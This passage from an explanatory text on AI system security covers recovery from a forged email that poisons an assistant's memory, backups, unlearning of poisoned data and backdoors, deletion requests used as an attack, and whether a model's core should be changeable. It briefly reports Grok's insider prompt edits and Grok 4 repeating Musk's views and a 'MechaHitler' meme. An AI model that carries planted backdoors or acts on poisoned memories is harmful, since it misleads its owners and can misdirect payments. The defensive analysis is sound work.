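Lawmakers have paid more attention to weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders as well as outsiders (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The bill's critical safety incidents include unauthorised modification of weights that has certain results, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar category limited to "deliberate, malicious" modification. Neither definition would cover the Grok edits, because they changed a prompt rather than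 weights. Anthropic's wording would also exclude changes to weights that an employee believed would help.

### Tracing and restoring

When a bad change gets through anyway, the owner has to find what it affected. If the system keeps derivation records, a program can start from the bad input and follow them forward:

```
affected = { forged email }
repeat until nothing new is added:
    add every entry or action derived from something in affected
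```

Suppose the forged email gave a new account for the supplier Brann. The program finds a note with the account number, a payment, and a monthly summary based on the note and twelve genuine invoices. The owner can delete the note and rebuild the summary from the invoices, but has to call the bank about the payment. ClawMMU's revocation counters would invalidate the summary's label without anyone having to find every copy of it.

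This search misses anything whose link to the email has been removed. A cautious owner can instead treat everything the assistant wrote after reading the email as suspect. This catches what the search misses but also discards unaffected work, and more of it the later the owner discovers the forgery.

Backups have the same timing problem. Suppose the owner backs up the assistant's memory every seven days, the forged email arrives on day 10, and the owner discovers it on day 25.

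| Backup | Contains the forged account? | Effect of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | No | Removes it, but loses 18 days of honest learning |
| Day 14 | Yes | Brings it back |
| Day 21 | Yes | Brings it back |

The backups from days 14 and 21 are exact copies of a corrupted memory, so they pass every digest and signature check. If the owner keeps only the two latest backups, no clean backup remains by day 25. A planted memory may do nothing for months, so an owner should keep some backups for at least that long.

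The owner can recover most of the lost learning by restoring the backup from day 7 and replaying the later inputs without the forged email. This requires a log of the original inputs, because the assistant's own notes may already contain the forgery. The replay must also run with payments and outgoing mail switched off, or the assistant may repeat payments and emails it made the first time. A language model will not write exactly the same notes again, but none of the new notes will derive from the forged email.

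*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers whose models keep learning in service to treat each retrained model as a new one and test it accordingly. It also advises them to track changes to data and models so that they can roll back after collecting poisoned data.

### Removing an influence from weights

Deleting a note removes it from the memory, but deleting a training example does not remove its effect on weights that have already learned from it. Subtracting the change the example originally made can give the wrong result, because later training may have changed how much of that effect remains. For example, if a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees, a poisoned example of 8 moves it to 4, and an honest example of 2 then moves it to 3. Without the poison, the weight would have ended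 at 1. The owner should therefore subtract 2, because the honest example has already halved the poison's effect. Subtracting the original 4 would give −1.

In this example anyone can calculate the right correction. In a large network, every later training step depends on all the earlier ones in complicated ways, and the dependable method is to train again without the bad data. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation. It trains a separate model on each shard of the data, as Levine and Feizi's voting scheme does. To remove one example, the owner retrains only the model that saw it. This saves little computation if the poisoned data is spread across many shards. When 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 50 shards, on average fewer than one shard contains none of them, so the owner has to retrain almost every model.

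Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights instead, for instance by training the model to do worse on a "forget set" of unwanted examples without getting worse on the rest. *Machine unlearning* usually refers to methods of this kind, and researchers often judge them by whether the model still reproduces the unwanted text. *Position* (2026) argues that poisoning makes a better test. A model may stop reproducing the examples an attacker planted and still behave as the attacker intended.

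Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues gave current unlearning methods a forget set made up entirely of poisoned examples. *Position* reports that the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. The test favoured the defender, because an owner who discovers a backdoor will seldom have a list of the examples that caused it.

Narrower repairs can still work. Souly and colleagues weakened a known backdoor by training directly against the behaviour it produced. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites the failure of general unlearning methods and proposes a method designed specifically for backdoors. Even if a repair disables the known trigger, the attacker may have planted others. Restoring saved clean weights is a much surer remedy, as is removing a separate adapter if new learning was confined to it.

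Unlearning is another way to change a model. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attackers who submit deletion requests chosen to change a model's reasoning and answers. A company that lets users request deletions therefore has to check how those deletions affect the model as carefully as it checks new training data.

### Whether a core should be changeable at all

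Every safeguard on changes adds people, keys and programs to the trusted base, so some designers would rather have a core that nobody can change. A single published digest is then always enough to check the core, and an attacker has no approver to deceive or bribe. A fixed core also resists the kind of slow drift that moved the intrusion detector's boundary. The harmful changes to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 came from people who already had access, and a prompt fixed at release would have prevented both.

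The main argument against making a core unchangeable is that the people who write it make mistakes. Some of Grok 4's faults in July 2025 did not come from a bad edit. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", and when they asked what it thought, it looked up Musk's opinions. xAI corrected both faults by changing the prompt. Even the most carefully written core can contain mistakes, as Lean's kernel did. If its developers had made the code unchangeable in June 2026, it would still accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and every attacker would know how to exploit the flaw. The NCSC warns that learning from users gives attackers a way in, but it also notes that continual learning can help a model stay secure as conditions change and give attackers a "moving target".

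A fixed core still requires trust in whoever runs the server, because they can replace the whole system with one that has a different core. Attackers will therefore target those people and the holders of the keys that identify the genuine version. If the design provides no official way to change the core, operators will probably make urgent corrections by replacing the whole system, with less review than an ordinary amendment would get.

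Nobody appears to have measured whether errors that owners could not correct cause more harm than changes they should not have allowed. The cases so far favour a core that owners can amend, but only slowly and with several approvals. Owners could still make some parts much harder to change than others. The definition of modus ponens will never need an update, although the program that applies it may. A supplier's account number will need one as soon as the supplier changes banks.

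Changes that restrict an agent can also be made easier to approve than changes that give it more power. An owner might let any one key holder suspend an agent's permission to make payments, but require three of five, and a week's public notice, to extend that permission. Someone who stole one key could then interrupt the service but not redirect money. The rule that sets these thresholds needs at least as much protection as anything it governs. If two key holders can amend it, an attacker with two keys can change "three of five" to "one of five" and then approve any other change alone.
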